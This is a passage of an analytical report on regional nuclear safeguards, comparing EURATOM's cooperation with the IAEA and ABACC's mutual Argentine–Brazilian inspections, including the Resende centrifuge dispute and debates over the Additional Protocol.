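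Under the new arrangements, each body decides for itself which inspection activities it needs. Their shared tasks under the 1973 agreement are also separate from EURATOM's work under its own treaty. As a result, the IAEA no longer has to match the extra inspectors that EURATOM can still send to satisfy a foreign supplier, a requirement that had made observation so expensive.

The quarterly reactor visits come closest to delegation. When a EURATOM inspector makes one alone, the IAEA depends largely on a camera that EURATOM may have installed. The IAEA can still reach an independent conclusion if it can tell whether anyone has tampered with the camera or moved it. In 1995, according to Thorstensen and Chitumbo, engineers were still working on a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems. At the time, the two bodies were testing the arrangement at selected reactors and preparing to introduce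 it fully.

The law also limits how far the IAEA can work without EURATOM. "One job, one person" could mean an IAEA inspector working alone. Mildenstein advises caution here, because the 1973 agreement rests on cooperation and the working papers for the New Partnership Approach don't have the same legal force. As a Commission lawyer she has an interest in the answer, but the Protocol supports her, since it builds routine inspection around EURATOM's activities.

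### How much it saved

The IAEA's inspection effort in these states fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200 by 1995, a reduction of 60%. Two large plants closed in the same period, however, so the new approach can't take credit for all of it. Thorstensen and Chitumbo mention both causes but don't separate them. They do give figures for three individual plants:

| Plant | IAEA person-days a year before | After | Complication |
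|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | None given |
| Mixed-oxide plant | about 410 | 290 (in 1993) | None given |
| Mixed-oxide plant | about 650 | 330 | Not fully operating |

These three plants account for about 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved. The third was partly idle and had also given up a labour-intensive scheme for tracking batches of mixed material, so it's unclear how much of its saving would have lasted at full production. The other two saved about 505 person-days, or 28% of the total reduction. The new approach probably saved more than that, because it also covered reactors and stores, but these figures don't show how much.

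The reduction at the German plant reached 86% because the effects of several changes multiplied. Inspectors made fewer visits, one inspector was enough for the visits between stocktakings, and inspectors did only what the IAEA's own criteria required.

The figures count only IAEA inspectors. If a EURATOM inspector took over a task, the IAEA no longer counted it, but the operator still had to let someone in and stop work for the measurement. The IAEA officials list several benefits for operators, including less time spent on inspections and fewer conflicting demands from the two inspectorates. They are probably right, since one set of procedures is easier to follow than two, but they give no numbers.

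The 1992 changes freed IAEA resources for regions with weaker arrangements, and World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal* (2010) describes this as their purpose. In the mid-1990s, those regions included the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

### New access for the IAEA

The 1973 agreement and the New Partnership Approach both concern material that operators have declared. The IAEA needed the Additional Protocol to look for undeclared activities. The protocol took effect for EURATOM's non-nuclear-weapon states on 30 April 2004, and states that entered the EU later also joined it.

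The Additional Protocol changed who reports to the IAEA. Part of what it covers lies outside the EURATOM treaty, so the Commission had no authority to report on it. Under the division Mildenstein describes, states report on nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, on exports of specialized equipment, and on their plans for the next ten years. The Commission reports on uranium mines and on material exempt from safeguards. Both are responsible for descriptions of buildings on nuclear sites and for information about certain kinds of waste.

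A government's safeguards declarations may reach the IAEA through three channels. According to Češarek's *Safeguards-Related Activities in Slovenia since 2000*, a 2022 account from the Slovenian regulator, the Commission prepares some of Slovenia's declarations and sends them to the IAEA. The regulator prepares others, sending some directly and a few through the Commission.

Some countries avoid part of this by asking the Commission, in a "side letter", to collect information within the country about dual-use goods, research and development plans and send it to the IAEA for them. This is convenient for a state with a small administration, but the Commission takes on the work of collecting the information without becoming an inspector of these activities.

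The Additional Protocol also lets IAEA inspectors visit more places and collect environmental samples there. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but sometimes only two hours or less. In Slovenia they make about one such visit a year. In June 2020 they gave the regulator's representative two hours' notice at the end of a routine inspection.

With this wider access, the IAEA could reduce some of its routine work. "Integrated safeguards" apply in a state once the agency has concluded that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. Slovenia reached this stage in 2005. The IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) announced that the agency and the Commission had agreed in January 2010 on arrangements for integrated safeguards in all the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities. Olli Heinonen, then head of the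 IAEA's safeguards department, expected this to reduce the burden on states and the agency's inspection work.

According to Södersten, states get fewer routine inspections in exchange for allowing some at short notice or with no notice. An operator who can predict the next visit has time to hide something, so a few unpredictable visits can deter diversion as effectively as a larger number of scheduled ones.

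Unpredictable inspections are harder for two bodies to coordinate, however. EURATOM has to take part in the IAEA's short-notice random inspections but learns of them only 24 to 48 hours ahead, so it keeps inspectors on standby. The Commission counted 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some of which it made with the IAEA and at the IAEA's request. IAEA inspectors also made some unannounced visits alone, without telling the Commission beforehand. Mildenstein still lists these inspections among the unsettled points between the two bodies.

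The total burden may not have fallen everywhere. Češarek reports that the number of international inspections in Slovenia stayed fairly stable after integrated safeguards began, mostly between six and ten a year. Slovenia is a small country with one nuclear power plant, so there may not have been much to cut.

EURATOM had more than 130 inspectors in 2016, who carried out 1,167 inspections across the EU, slightly fewer than in 2014. About 60% of the 2016 inspections were joint inspections with the IAEA, so the two bodies still spend a lot of time in the same plants. These figures count visits, not person-days, so they can't show whether the savings of the 1990s lasted.

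### Is the regional layer redundant?

The Additional Protocol strengthened the argument that the EU no longer needs a regional inspectorate. EURATOM does little to look for undeclared activities, and it doesn't routinely take the environmental samples that might reveal them. Even Mildenstein, who works for the Commission, calls EURATOM a "mere information broker" between the states and the IAEA under the Protocol.

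The IAEA's way of planning inspections has also moved away from EURATOM's. Under its "state-level concept", the agency assesses each country as a whole, including its industry and technical capabilities, and plans its inspections there accordingly. EURATOM's powers mainly concern operators, and it has no authority to assess a member state in this way.

Another objection is that EU members pay two inspectorates to watch countries that few people suspect of building a bomb. They fund EURATOM's inspectors, and they also make the largest contribution to the IAEA's regular budget, as Daures (2010) notes in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security in the European Union*, written for the Commission.

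But EURATOM does several things that the IAEA doesn't. It covers all civilian material in France, while the IAEA inspects only selected plants there. Its safeguards start with uranium ore, before the IAEA's apply, and it can punish companies. It also carries out the EU's commitments under cooperation agreements with nine other countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia.

A recent case shows why punishment matters. IAEA inspectors used their wider access in an EU country and found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. The operator had written it off as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site, poorly stored. Mildenstein doubts that this was diversion and attributes it to the operator's unreliable accounting. The IAEA passed on its findings and took no action against the state, while the Commission issued a formal warning in June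 2021.

She rightly presents this as evidence that the two systems complement each other, but it also shows a failure on EURATOM's part. EURATOM was responsible for checking that operator's accounts, and its inspectors have a right of access to "all places", yet the other inspectorate found the material. The sanction was also the mildest one available, and a national regulator could have issued something similar.

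The serious alternative to EURATOM would be a national authority in every member state, working directly with the IAEA. Finland and Sweden could probably manage this fairly easily, since their authorities already know the plants and the accounts. Germany and Spain would have to build a safeguards authority from very little. The IAEA would have to deal with many separate accounting systems instead of one, and match the records of shipments between countries. For declared material, this would be a lot of effort to remove a layer that already works. The argument that EURATOM is redundant is much stronger for undeclared material, where EURATOM mostly forwards documents.

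The Commission would rather adapt the IAEA's approach than give up its own role. According to *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards*, senior managers of the two bodies set up a "Reflection Group" in June 2011 to find ways for the IAEA to make better use of EURATOM. The Commission suggested that the state-level concept might benefit from a regional counterpart, which could take into account that a reactor in one member state gets its fuel from another and that the same inspectors check both. Mildenstein thinks the state-level concept and the New Partnership Approach can coexist, but only if the two bodies renegotiate some of their working arrangements.

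Having the IAEA do less could also remove the duplication. *The role of regional systems in international non-proliferation safeguards* argues for considering this. The IAEA spends a large part of its effort in states that are very unlikely to break the NPT, because it has to avoid discriminating between states. Giving more responsibility to regional and national systems would free inspectors for places where the risk is greater.

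That is a sensible use of resources, but taken far enough it becomes the delegation that Blix ruled out, and countries outside Europe would again have to trust Europeans to inspect themselves. The material behind the 2021 warning is a reason for caution, because IAEA inspectors found it in a country that EURATOM was already inspecting.

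## ABACC: two rival states that inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were competitors, unlike the six founders of EURATOM, who were already allies when they agreed to common inspections. From the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, mostly under military governments, both South American countries tried to master every stage of making nuclear fuel, and each had reason to wonder whether the other wanted a bomb.

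Brazil agreed in 1975 to buy a complete nuclear industry from West Germany, including eight reactors, under strict safeguards. The plan faltered, and the Brazilian army, navy and air force each started a secret programme outside those safeguards. Only the navy's succeeded, by enriching uranium in centrifuges. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Argentina built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu that used gaseous diffusion. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators enrich the uranium further, so its existence is weak evidence of what they intend.

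IAEA inspectors covered only part of these programmes. The agency's agreements with the two countries applied to particular plants and materials, mostly from abroad, and left out much of what the countries had built themselves. Both governments had rejected the NPT as discriminatory. They also claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for example to dig canals, although any device that could do this would also work as a bomb. A secret Brazilian document from 1984 listed such explosives as an aim of the military programme. Researchers who have since studied declassified archives have found no clear evidence that either country started building a weapon, but both were developing technology that would have made building one easier.

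### From visits to inspections

The military governments signed a first agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1980. Civilian presidents then took office, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina in 1983 and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985, and began a series of joint declarations, which Nuclear Engineering International lists:

| Date | Place | What the two countries agreed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Foz do Iguaçu | A joint working group on nuclear policy |
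| December 1986 | Brasília | Nuclear cooperation as a way to build confidence |
| July 1987 | Viedma | An end to secrecy about their programmes |
| April 1988 | Iperó | A permanent committee in place of the working group |
| November 1988 | Ezeiza | Further dialogue and cooperation |
| July 1990 | Buenos Aires | Support for the earlier agreements |
| November 1990 | Foz do Iguaçu | A common accounting system, mutual inspections and talks with the IAEA |

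The declarations were fairly vague until 1990, but they came with visits to specific nuclear sites. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organization, a Brazilian delegation visited Pilcaniyeu in 1987. The next year Alfonsín went to Aramar, the Brazilian navy's centrifuge plant at Iperó, and Sarney toured nuclear installations at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires. Each government had also privately told the other when it learned to enrich uranium, Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1987.

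A tour of a plant is much weaker than an inspection, because the hosts choose what to show and the guests don't weigh material or check it against the books. But the visits gave each side some idea of what the other had built and where. They also committed the presidents personally, since a leader who had shown his neighbour around a plant would find it embarrassing to refuse him access later.

By 1990 Argentina and Brazil had new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor. Collor symbolically closed a shaft at an air force site that the Brazilian press had linked to a planned nuclear test. In November 1990 he and Menem agreed to the common accounting system. Their foreign ministers signed a treaty establishing it on 18 July 1991 in Guadalajara, Mexico, and the IAEA published the text as *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991).

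Under the Guadalajara agreement, the two countries may use nuclear material and plants only for peaceful purposes. They may not make, test, acquire or store nuclear weapons, or carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions. The agreement also created ABACC to check compliance. Both congresses approved it, and it took effect on 12 December 1991. The next day the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which brought in the IAEA's inspectors.

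### The Common System and the people who run it

ABACC applies a set of rules called the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. *30 years of ABACC*, by Marzo, Maceiras and three colleagues, describes how the system works. All five work for the agency, so they know the procedures well but are not neutral judges of the results.

The rules come in three layers. An annex to the Guadalajara agreement contains the basic principles, such as when safeguards on material begin and end, and the two countries can change it only by amending the treaty. The general procedures below it cover records, measurements, transfers and inspections, and ABACC's governing body can update them. An "application manual" sets out the details for each plant, much as a Commission decision does under EURATOM.

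How often inspectors visit depends on the type of plant, the material in it and how long it would take to turn that material into a weapon. Good measurements, seals and cameras can also affect how often they visit. Argentina and Brazil first designed the system around the IAEA's older agreements for particular plants, then rewrote it to match the 1972 template after they decided to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.

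EURATOM gets its accounts directly from companies, whereas ABACC gets them from the two states. Each state forwards lists of stock changes, for instance monthly, and a material balance and physical stock list, for instance yearly. Both countries kept their national safeguards authorities, so a Brazilian operator, like a Finnish one, has three bodies overseeing it. ABACC verifies what the two countries do, and Marzo and colleagues stress that it is not a shared national authority.

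ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an organization with few permanent staff. A Commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians sets the guidelines and supervises the work. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians runs the inspections, with eleven administrative and support staff. The two top officials, the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary, swap posts every year.

Each government nominates inspectors who work in its nuclear industry, the Commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. Argentines inspect plants in Brazil, and Brazilians inspect plants in Argentina. Under EURATOM, by contrast, a German inspector may check a German plant.

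At the end of 2024, ABACC had 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors on its list. It used 55 of them that year, for a total of 543 inspector-days in the field, or about ten days each. The Argentines averaged about 14 days and the Brazilians about 6, because the Argentines inspect Brazil, which needed more inspection that year.

Ten days a year is not much practice for a job that involves sampling uranium and checking surveillance cameras. But the inspectors work with nuclear technology the rest of the year, so they know how a plant operates and may notice when something is odd. ABACC also runs regular training, and its courses and workshops had 51 participants in 2024. In December 2025 it trained six of its own inspectors together with six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants.

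### From briefing to report

An inspection starts at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Suppose two Argentine inspectors are about to visit a uranium fuel plant in Brazil. The operations unit tells them which accounting zones to inspect, whether the plant is running and whether any earlier discrepancy is unresolved. The unit and the inspectors decide together what to measure and which items to sample. The accounting unit gives the inspectors working papers listing the stock verified at the last inspection, the changes since then and the stock that should be there now. The inspectors also collect seals, sampling flasks and measuring instruments.

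At the plant, the inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports Brazil sent to ABACC. They count and identify containers, weigh some of them, and use portable instruments to measure the uranium without opening the containers. They may take samples for laboratory analysis. They also check the operator's scales and instruments, review the camera recordings, and examine and replace seals.

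The inspectors then return to Rio and write their report. It must include their measurements and conclusions, including whether they think the planned checks suited that plant. It must also be detailed enough for someone else to continue the work, because the inspectors go back to their normal jobs afterwards. Headquarters evaluates the results again and sends its conclusions to the Brazilian safeguards authority.

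Suppose the books list 60 containers and the inspectors find 59. ABACC follows up every discrepancy immediately, with an urgency that depends on the material, the amount and the strategic importance of the plant. The operator may have moved the missing container to another accounting zone and recorded it late. If the inspectors find it there with the right contents, only the accounts need correcting.

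If nobody can explain the missing container, the discrepancy may become an "anomaly", which the secretariat must report to the Commission. The Commission then informs Brazil. If Brazil is found to have broken the agreement, the Commission informs both governments, and Brazil must correct the breach. ABACC can also carry out a special inspection, with access to additional places or information, when a routine visit and the state's explanations are not enough.

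ABACC cannot force a government to comply. In a serious case of non-compliance, NTI expects the IAEA to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. If Brazil cheated, Argentina would also know, which was the main reason for letting Argentine inspectors into the plant.

### More material, much the same staff

ABACC carried out more than 3,200 inspections in its first 30 years. In *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, Marzo (2025), who was ABACC's Secretary in 2024, puts the total at more than 3,500, including over 350 unannounced inspections.

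In 2021 the agency covered 75 facilities and other locations, 50 in Argentina and 25 in Brazil. They included five enrichment plants, eight power reactors and thirteen research reactors or similar units, some of them still under construction. More than half of the 75 were laboratories, storage sites and other smaller installations. The list for the end of 2024 has the same numbers in every category.

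| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 114 | 112 | 119 |
| ABACC cameras | 34 | 47 | 45 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 49 | 45 |

The 2025 figures come from ABACC's website, which also gives 98 inspectors and 75 facilities for that year. These inspection counts exclude visits to check plant design, of which there were 61 in 2024.

ABACC's 2020 inspections took 889 inspector-days, including preparation and reporting, despite the pandemic. The 2024 figure of 543 days covers only time in the field, so the difference doesn't show that ABACC cut back. ABACC separately reports about 1,200 days of inspector "availability" for 2024, which is probably a closer comparison, though it may not cover exactly the same activities. That figure also fits Marzo's estimate that three or four inspectors are on a mission on an average day.

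ABACC's inspectors spent 60% more days in the field in 2024 than in 2023, mainly because the operator of Brazil's Angra 2 reactor was moving spent fuel into dry storage. The transfer lasted from April to September, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. Fuel is hard to check once it is in a dry storage container, so it makes sense to watch it go in. But a single transfer can use up much of a small inspectorate's spare capacity.

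ABACC faces similar long-term pressure. Over its first 30 years, the stock of uranium under its control tripled and the stock of plutonium grew fivefold, while the number of officers stayed the same. By 2025 the two countries held 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material. That total includes low-enriched uranium and the plutonium in spent fuel, both of which would need difficult further processing before they could be used in weapons, so the two countries couldn't quickly make 4,780 bombs.

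According to NTI, ABACC had spent around $20 million by the time it had made just over 1,200 inspections. That is under $17,000 per inspection, which is cheap for an international inspectorate, but the full cost was higher if the inspectors' employers kept paying their salaries during missions.

### Did inspection create the trust?

Anyone who wants to copy ABACC, including for countries that compete in AI, needs to know whether the agency led the two rivals to trust each other or could be created only because they already trusted each other.

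ABACC officials mostly say that trust between the two countries came before the agency. Marzo says that ABACC "arises from" a process of building mutual trust. In 2025 ABACC likewise described its creation as a reflection of the trust between the two countries. These statements carry some weight because claiming to have ended the rivalry would flatter the agency more.

Historical research dates the start of cooperation even earlier, to the period of military rule. In *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, Dunlap challenges the usual picture of those years as purely hostile. He argues that nuclear officials made significant and unexpected progress towards technical cooperation because the two countries were in a similar geopolitical position. Both wanted advanced nuclear technology and resented rules that the nuclear powers had written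 for everyone else. In his dissertation, Dunlap finds a serious and continuous diplomatic effort at nuclear cooperation alongside the competition.

A draft cooperation agreement in the Wilson Center's digital archive, probably from 1968, refers to ties of collaboration that the two countries had "already established". This is limited evidence of earlier collaboration, because diplomats routinely open treaties with friendly phrases, and the two governments didn't sign a nuclear cooperation agreement until 1980. But officials who planned to cooperate in the 1960s can't have regarded the other country simply as an enemy.

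The case for the agency's own contribution is that the presidents' friendship made inspections possible, but repeated inspections led the two countries to rely on each other. The declarations of the 1980s guaranteed little, because a new president could have dropped them and nobody was counting the uranium. Only the 1991 agreement made inspection a legal duty and gave each country regular access to the other's plants. Inspections have since continued through many changes of government.

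Argentina and Brazil signed the founding treaty of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, in March 1991, four months before they signed the agreement that created ABACC. Some supporters nevertheless credit ABACC with opening the way to Mercosur. Trade between the two countries did grow sevenfold in the five years after the nuclear agreement, but the removal of tariffs is a more obvious reason for that than nuclear inspections. The nuclear talks may still have made the trade agreement easier to negotiate.

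ABACC could have produced only limited trust. Soares, Januário and Valdivieso (2020) argue in *La cooperación nuclear Argentino Brasileña* that Brazil remained reluctant to commit to a nuclear partnership with Argentina, even after the rapprochement seemed secure. They attribute this to power politics and to successive governments' insistence on sovereignty. If they are right, three decades of inspection convinced Brazil that Argentina wasn't building a bomb but didn't persuade it to merge important parts of its nuclear programme with Argentina's.

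The order of events suggests that ABACC mostly reflected trust that already existed. By the time its first inspectors set out in 1992, the leaders had already visited the most sensitive plants and the governments had agreed on the accounting rules. The agency added knowledge of how much material each country's neighbour had, and a system that no longer depended on particular presidents. This view is hard to test, because no similar pair of rivals made the same declarations without setting up an inspectorate.

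*Analyzing ABACC as a System* (Wright, 2020), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, considers a similar body for Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Wright points to parallels with Argentina and Brazil, such as rivalry and the wish for technological independence. But Argentina and Brazil had several years of working groups and visits before they sent inspectors, and states that lack this preparation would not gain it by copying the agency's structure.

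### Control by two governments

Cross-inspection is a good answer to the charge that countries are inspecting themselves, at least for the two neighbours. An Argentine inspector has little reason to overlook missing uranium in Brazil, since Argentina would be among the first to suffer from a Brazilian bomb.

Mutual inspection reassures other countries much less. If the two governments both wanted to hide something, each could tell its inspectors to go easy on the other. This worry has some basis, because both governments shared the resentment of outside control that Dunlap describes. Argentina and Brazil addressed it by inviting in the IAEA, whose inspectors have to reach their own conclusions. At the 2026 NPT review conference, Brazil argued that bilateral and multilateral inspections "reinforce one another".

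Inspectors may also feel pressure from their regular jobs. They work in the nuclear industry of the country that nominates them and return to it after each mission, so an inspector who causes a diplomatic row might worry about promotion at home. ABACC's defenders reply that inspectors take instructions only from the agency during a mission, and that their industrial experience makes them better at the work. That experience also creates a risk for the inspected plant, because an engineer from a competing enrichment programme is well placed to learn from its centrifuges. The two countries therefore had to develop methods that let inspectors check an enrichment plant without seeing how the technology works.

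Marzo calls ABACC "independent from the two governments" and lists such independence among the conditions for any credible regional system. ABACC's structure only partly supports this description. The two governments choose the members of its Commission, two Argentines and two Brazilians, and there is no neutral member to break a tie. The Commission also receives reports of anomalies, so a government accused of cheating has half the seats on the body that hears the accusation.

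The secretariat has a stronger claim to independence than the Commission. It reaches the technical conclusions, and if one country came under suspicion, six of the secretariat's twelve members would be from the other. It also sends inspection reports to the IAEA, which would make it hard for the Commission to suppress an awkward finding. These protections are sensible, but they have had no severe public test. In 2024, the secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement, so that year's result doesn't show how the Commission's four members would respond to evidence of a violation.

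ABACC also lacks EURATOM's power to sanction operators. If a Brazilian company failed to announce an export, as Advanced Nuclear Fuels did in Germany, ABACC would notify the Brazilian authority, and an unresolved case would go to ABACC's Commission and then to the government. Only Brazil could punish the company.

This is less of a handicap than it would be for EURATOM, because Argentina and Brazil both have national safeguards authorities that could step in, while Germany and Spain do not. The Guadalajara agreement also has the force of law in both Argentina and Brazil. ABACC was set up to guard against a secret government programme, and sanctions on operators would do little to prevent one. Threatening to put administrators into Aramar would have meant threatening the Brazilian navy. But EURATOM's system is stronger against ordinary carelessness by a company, because the regional body can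 act even if the national government would rather not.

The two programmes have also become less equal. Brazil had half as many installations as Argentina in 2024 but accounted for 71% of the field days and 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections. The spent-fuel transfer explains part of the difference in days. The unannounced inspections are probably due more to Brazil's enrichment plants, for which ABACC and the IAEA have agreed on such visits. Both countries have the same rights under the agreement, but Brazil is now inspected more and has more technology to protect from inspectors.

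## ABACC and the IAEA: shared inspections and three disputes

ABACC had been inspecting for about two years when the Quadripartite Agreement took effect on 4 March 1994 and gave the IAEA the right to inspect everything alongside it. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Marzo and colleagues explain that the IAEA accepted the existing agreement as meeting both countries' safeguards duties under the treaty. Both therefore joined on safeguards terms they had already negotiated, which included a role for ABACC.

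Brazil and the IAEA have since disagreed about how much inspectors may see at an enrichment plant, whether they may search for undeclared activity, and how to keep track of submarine fuel.

### The terms of the Quadripartite Agreement

The agreement (reproduced in Conference on Disarmament, 1992) applies to all nuclear material in "all nuclear activities" in the two countries. This is broader than the NPT, which requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, and the difference matters for the submarine.

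Article 2 divides the work much as EURATOM's 1973 agreement does. ABACC applies the Common System, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings with its own measurements, taking account of the system's effectiveness. Article 3 requires both bodies to avoid unnecessary duplication.

ABACC is also the main channel between the IAEA and the two states. It gives the IAEA the information about nuclear material and plant design and notifies it of exports. Safeguards on used-up or irrecoverable material end only when ABACC and the IAEA both determine that it is in that condition.

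The IAEA needs the states' consent to each of its inspectors, and it seeks that consent through ABACC. The states also send any objection through ABACC, and the IAEA then has to propose someone else. They can't keep inspectors out indefinitely this way, because repeated refusals that impede inspections are referred to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of some of the agency's member states.

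Article 7 protects secrets by letting the IAEA require only the minimum information it needs. A state can also ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises or ABACC's, without taking copies to Vienna.

The board can call on ABACC or a state to take urgent action, even during a formal dispute. If it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has been diverted, it can also report this under the agency's statute, including to the UN Security Council. The board doesn't need proof of diversion to make such a report, so a state that hides too much risks being reported even if it has diverted nothing.

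### Shared cameras and unannounced visits

The agreement's protocol on cooperation requires each agency to reach its own conclusions but to work with the other whenever feasible. Marzo and colleagues consider the later guidelines for coordinating routine and ad hoc inspections a significant improvement. The two agencies revise the guidelines as circumstances change, for instance when ABACC acquires new technical abilities or when they need to divide costs differently. When revising them, the agencies also consider ABACC's "functional independence", so the IAEA can adjust its reliance on ABACC if that independence comes into doubt.

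The guidelines have led to about forty sets of common procedures for using safeguards equipment jointly, and the agencies agree in advance on what to buy. The agencies have also written joint inspection guidelines for power reactors and procedures for short-notice random inspections at two fuel fabrication plants. They had agreed on some procedures for the dry storage of spent fuel, which took up much of ABACC's time in 2024, and were still discussing others when Marzo and colleagues wrote.

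This arrangement resembles the New Partnership Approach between EURATOM and the IAEA. Marzo and colleagues call the ABACC arrangement efficient, but they don't say how many person-days it saved. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) describes ABACC and the IAEA as applying safeguards "separately and in parallel". They do reach their conclusions separately, but they share more equipment and planning than that phrase suggests.

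At enrichment plants the agencies rely on unannounced inspections and swipe samples. A plant licensed to make reactor fuel could switch to making more highly enriched uranium for a few weeks and switch back before the next scheduled visit. If inspectors make *n* visits a year on random days and the misuse lasts *d* days, the chance that at least one visit falls within it is about

1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ.

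Five visits a year would have a 35% chance of coinciding with misuse that lasted 30 days and a 76% chance if it lasted 90 days. Swipe samples make detection more likely, because particles of highly enriched uranium can stay on surfaces long after the operator has stopped making it. ABACC took 38 such samples in 2020. But both methods work only in plants that inspectors know about and can enter.

### Resende: inspecting centrifuges behind panels

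In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start a new enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, to make fuel for its power reactors. The navy had developed the centrifuges. When the IAEA came to check the plant, the centrifuges were hidden behind panels that Brazil refused to remove.

Brazilian officials said the design was unusually efficient and that inspectors might pass it on to competitors. Some analysts abroad suspected that Brazil wanted to hide where the design had come from. Inspectors from ABACC and the IAEA had already worked around similar panels at Aramar, the navy's smaller plant. But Resende was meant to enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and the IAEA wanted to see more there.

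An inspector can verify a good deal without seeing a centrifuge. Uranium goes into the plant, and an enriched product and a depleted remainder, the "tails", come out. Both the total weight and the weight of uranium-235 have to balance, which gives

product = feed × (feed share − tails share) / (product share − tails share),

where each share is the percentage of uranium-235. If the operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, at 0.711%, and leaves 0.3% in the tails, it should get 111 kg of reactor fuel at 4%. The same feed would yield only 4.6 kg at 90%, a typical level for weapons. Scales and instruments at the inlet and outlet would expose the difference.

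An operator could feed undeclared uranium into the part of the plant hidden from inspectors and take out the product there, and the declared figures would still balance. About six tonnes of natural uranium would be enough to produce a significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) at 90% enrichment. The IAEA therefore needed to know that the centrifuges had no undeclared connections and that nobody could rearrange them unnoticed to enrich the uranium further. To check this, inspectors had to see the pipes and valves, but not the rotors and bearings, which held most of the commercial secrets.

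The settlement followed roughly that line. IAEA inspectors visited the plant in October 2004, and by the end of November the agency and Brazil had agreed in principle on how to inspect it. The centrifuges stayed out of sight, but inspectors got a better view of the piping, valves and connections around them. The plant opened in 2006.

ABACC took part in the talks, and the methods that it and the IAEA had developed at Aramar gave the negotiators a starting point. It could also support Brazil's claim that the panels protected technology, because its Argentine inspectors, who had good reason to look for a weapons programme, worked under the same restrictions. But Argentina's acceptance of the restrictions was partly self-interested, since it had its own enrichment technology to protect and might one day want similar panels.

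The compromise is reasonable if the main risk is a hidden connection. It is weaker as a check on how much the plant could produce, because an inspector who can't see the machines can't easily count them or judge how well they work.

### The Additional Protocol: inspection and search

The Resende dispute concerned a plant that Brazil had declared, whereas the IAEA's Additional Protocol is meant for places a state has not declared. Without the protocol, the IAEA has the right to inspect such places under the Quadripartite Agreement only through a special inspection, which is an unusual and confrontational step.

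Neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed an additional protocol when Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich wrote *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, ahead of the 2015 NPT review conference. As the paper describes, the IAEA could therefore conclude each year only that the two countries' *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities, not that *all* their material had. Without that broader conclusion, neither country received the lighter routine inspections of integrated safeguards.

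The objections on record are mostly Brazil's:

- The protocol puts further demands on states without nuclear weapons, while those that have them are not keeping their promise to disarm.
- It would be expensive and would burden the nuclear industry with new regulations.
- Mutual inspection through ABACC already gives more assurance than an ordinary safeguards agreement.

Brazil has also become more concerned about military secrets. In a BBC News Brasil interview published in Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who heads the navy's nuclear development, opposed joining the protocol. He said Brazil could not negotiate away or accept anything that compromised its defence.

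The complaint about disarmament is fair, but Brazil accepted the NPT's unequal treatment of the two classes of states when it joined. The model protocol also partly addresses the worry about secrets, since its provisions for "managed access" let a state shield sensitive equipment during a visit, much as Brazil did at Resende. The navy could reply that it has more sensitive places than a commercial company does, and that foreign inspectors learn something just by choosing where to go.

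The argument about ABACC received some official support in June 2011 from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), then 46 governments that coordinate their nuclear export controls. The NSG met in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, to revise its rules on the most sensitive exports, which are equipment and technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from spent fuel. The old rule told suppliers only to "exercise restraint", and members had argued for seven years about what that should mean.

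The new rule requires the buyer to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Until it has both, the buyer may instead apply suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" approved by the IAEA's board. This exception let suppliers sell to Argentina and Brazil even though neither country had an Additional Protocol.

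Some commentators took this to mean that the NSG considered ABACC equivalent to the protocol. Jonas and colleagues argue instead that the NSG accepted ABACC as better than a safeguards agreement alone but not as good as the protocol, and that "pending this" expressed a hope that both countries would eventually sign. Goorevich chaired an NSG committee, so he was well placed to know what the members meant, but part of the argument rests on what Jonas and colleagues say one "must assume" the governments understood.

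The decision also depended on circumstances that another regional body might not share. Argentina and Brazil already had enrichment and reprocessing technology, so a sale would have added less to their capabilities. Their agreement had run for years without reported problems. Jonas and colleagues doubt that suppliers would automatically extend the same trust to a new group of states with a similar arrangement.

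The best argument that mutual inspection could replace a search for undeclared activity is that a secret Brazilian programme would probably draw some of its people and equipment from the declared industry. Argentine inspectors know that industry well and might notice missing staff or odd purchases that would mean little to an outsider. On this view, their visits are more useful than a right to search undeclared sites.

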